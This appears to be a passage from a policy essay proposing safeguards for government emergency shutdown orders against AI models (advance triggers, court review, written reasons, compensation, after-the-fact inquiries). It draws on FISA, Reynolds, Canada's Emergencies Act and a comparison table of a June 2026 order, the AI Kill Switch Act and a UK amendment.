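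The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews government wiretap requests, rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications up to 2012. That rate may overstate its deference, because its presiding judge said in 2013 that it had recently required substantive changes to about a quarter of the matters it considered. The judges usually heard only from the government, so a similar court for AI would need a lawyer with security clearance to argue against the government.

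Judges have also accepted claims of secrecy without checking them. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force plane sought the accident report, which the Air Force said contained military secrets. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force without reading the report. The report became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance but revealed no details of the secret equipment on board. A judge reviewing an AI order should at least have to read the evidence. In June there may have been little written evidence, since Maldonado writes that the government presented its evidence verbally and settled the matter through private letters.

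A duty to give written reasons would therefore help judges as well as companies. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census, because the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, did not match the record of how the secretary had decided. The census went out without it. Before the government restricts a closed American model, Maldonado would make it show that open or foreign models don't already have the same ability. She also wants a standard severity scale for jailbreaks, like the one for software flaws, so that "severe risk" would mean the same thing to officials and developers. Both measures would have helped in June, and neither has to delay an order by more than a few hours if testers have already compared the leading models.

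Compensation can make people more willing to report a danger. When bird flu reaches an American poultry farm, the Agriculture Department pays for healthy birds that it orders the farmer to kill, but not for birds that have already died of the disease. A farmer who reports early therefore loses less. The department paid more than $1 billion between 2022 and 2024, some of it to farms that caught the disease repeatedly. It then began requiring those farms to pass a safety audit before it would pay them again.

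An AI developer that reports a misbehaving model now risks a shutdown order and gets nothing for its honesty. It could receive compensation if the order was wrong, or if the developer reported promptly and followed its safety plan. Customers need protection too, since a small firm like Legion LegalTech may suffer more than the developer. Compensating them all could cost billions, and an official might prolong a mistaken order to avoid admitting that the government owed money. A judge or an outside reviewer should therefore decide whether the order was wrong.

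### Reviews afterwards

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 combines several of these devices. A declaration of a public order emergency lasts 30 days, the government must quickly ask Parliament to confirm it, and people harmed by the measures can claim compensation. An inquiry must begin within 60 days of the emergency's end. On February 14, 2022, the government used the act against truck drivers who had blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The emergency measures let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The House of Commons approved the declaration a week later, by 185 votes to 151, and the government withdrew it on February 23.

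A judge led the inquiry, which obtained cabinet documents and questioned the prime minister in public. In February 2023 he reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal threshold. In January 2024 a federal court ruled that it had not. The disagreement shows how hard the threshold was to apply, even with a year to consider it. But the government acted within hours, the emergency lasted nine days, and Canadians learned in detail why ministers had declared it. Americans have much less information about the June order, which lasted twice as long.

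California's plan of November 2026 would also require the state's emergency services office to investigate each shutdown, identify lessons and update its guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence, would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. An office outside the state's executive branch would be a better investigator, because the governor who oversees the emergency services office might have approved the shutdown.

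### The safeguards in three cases

The table applies these devices to the June 2026 order, the AI Kill Switch Act and Alex Sobel's proposed amendment in Britain.

| Safeguard | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set in advance | No | Yes, but loose | Yes, but limited to network attacks |
| Different people declare and act | No | No, the secretary only consults others | No |
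| Legislature must vote to continue | No | No | No, only a debate |
| Expiry date | No | No | No |
| Fast court review | No | Partly, no deadline for a ruling | Partly, against enforcement action |
| Written reasons | Partly, a letter without evidence | Partly, to Congress only | Partly, written notice |
| Compensation | No | No | Yes, if a court awards it |
| Review afterwards | No | Partly | Partly, by the operator |

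The AI Kill Switch Act is rated only "partly" for review because the audit in the U.S. Congress text would check whether the company obeyed the order, not whether the order was right. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract a congressional supermajority, which could override a veto, so there may be a chance to add the missing safeguards.

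All eight safeguards restrain an official who acts. An official who ignored a real warning would violate none of them. In the United States, she would also rarely have to explain herself, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress could change that by requiring the secretary to answer each serious incident report within 48 hours, either with an order or with written reasons for not giving one, and to send a copy to the committees that oversee her.
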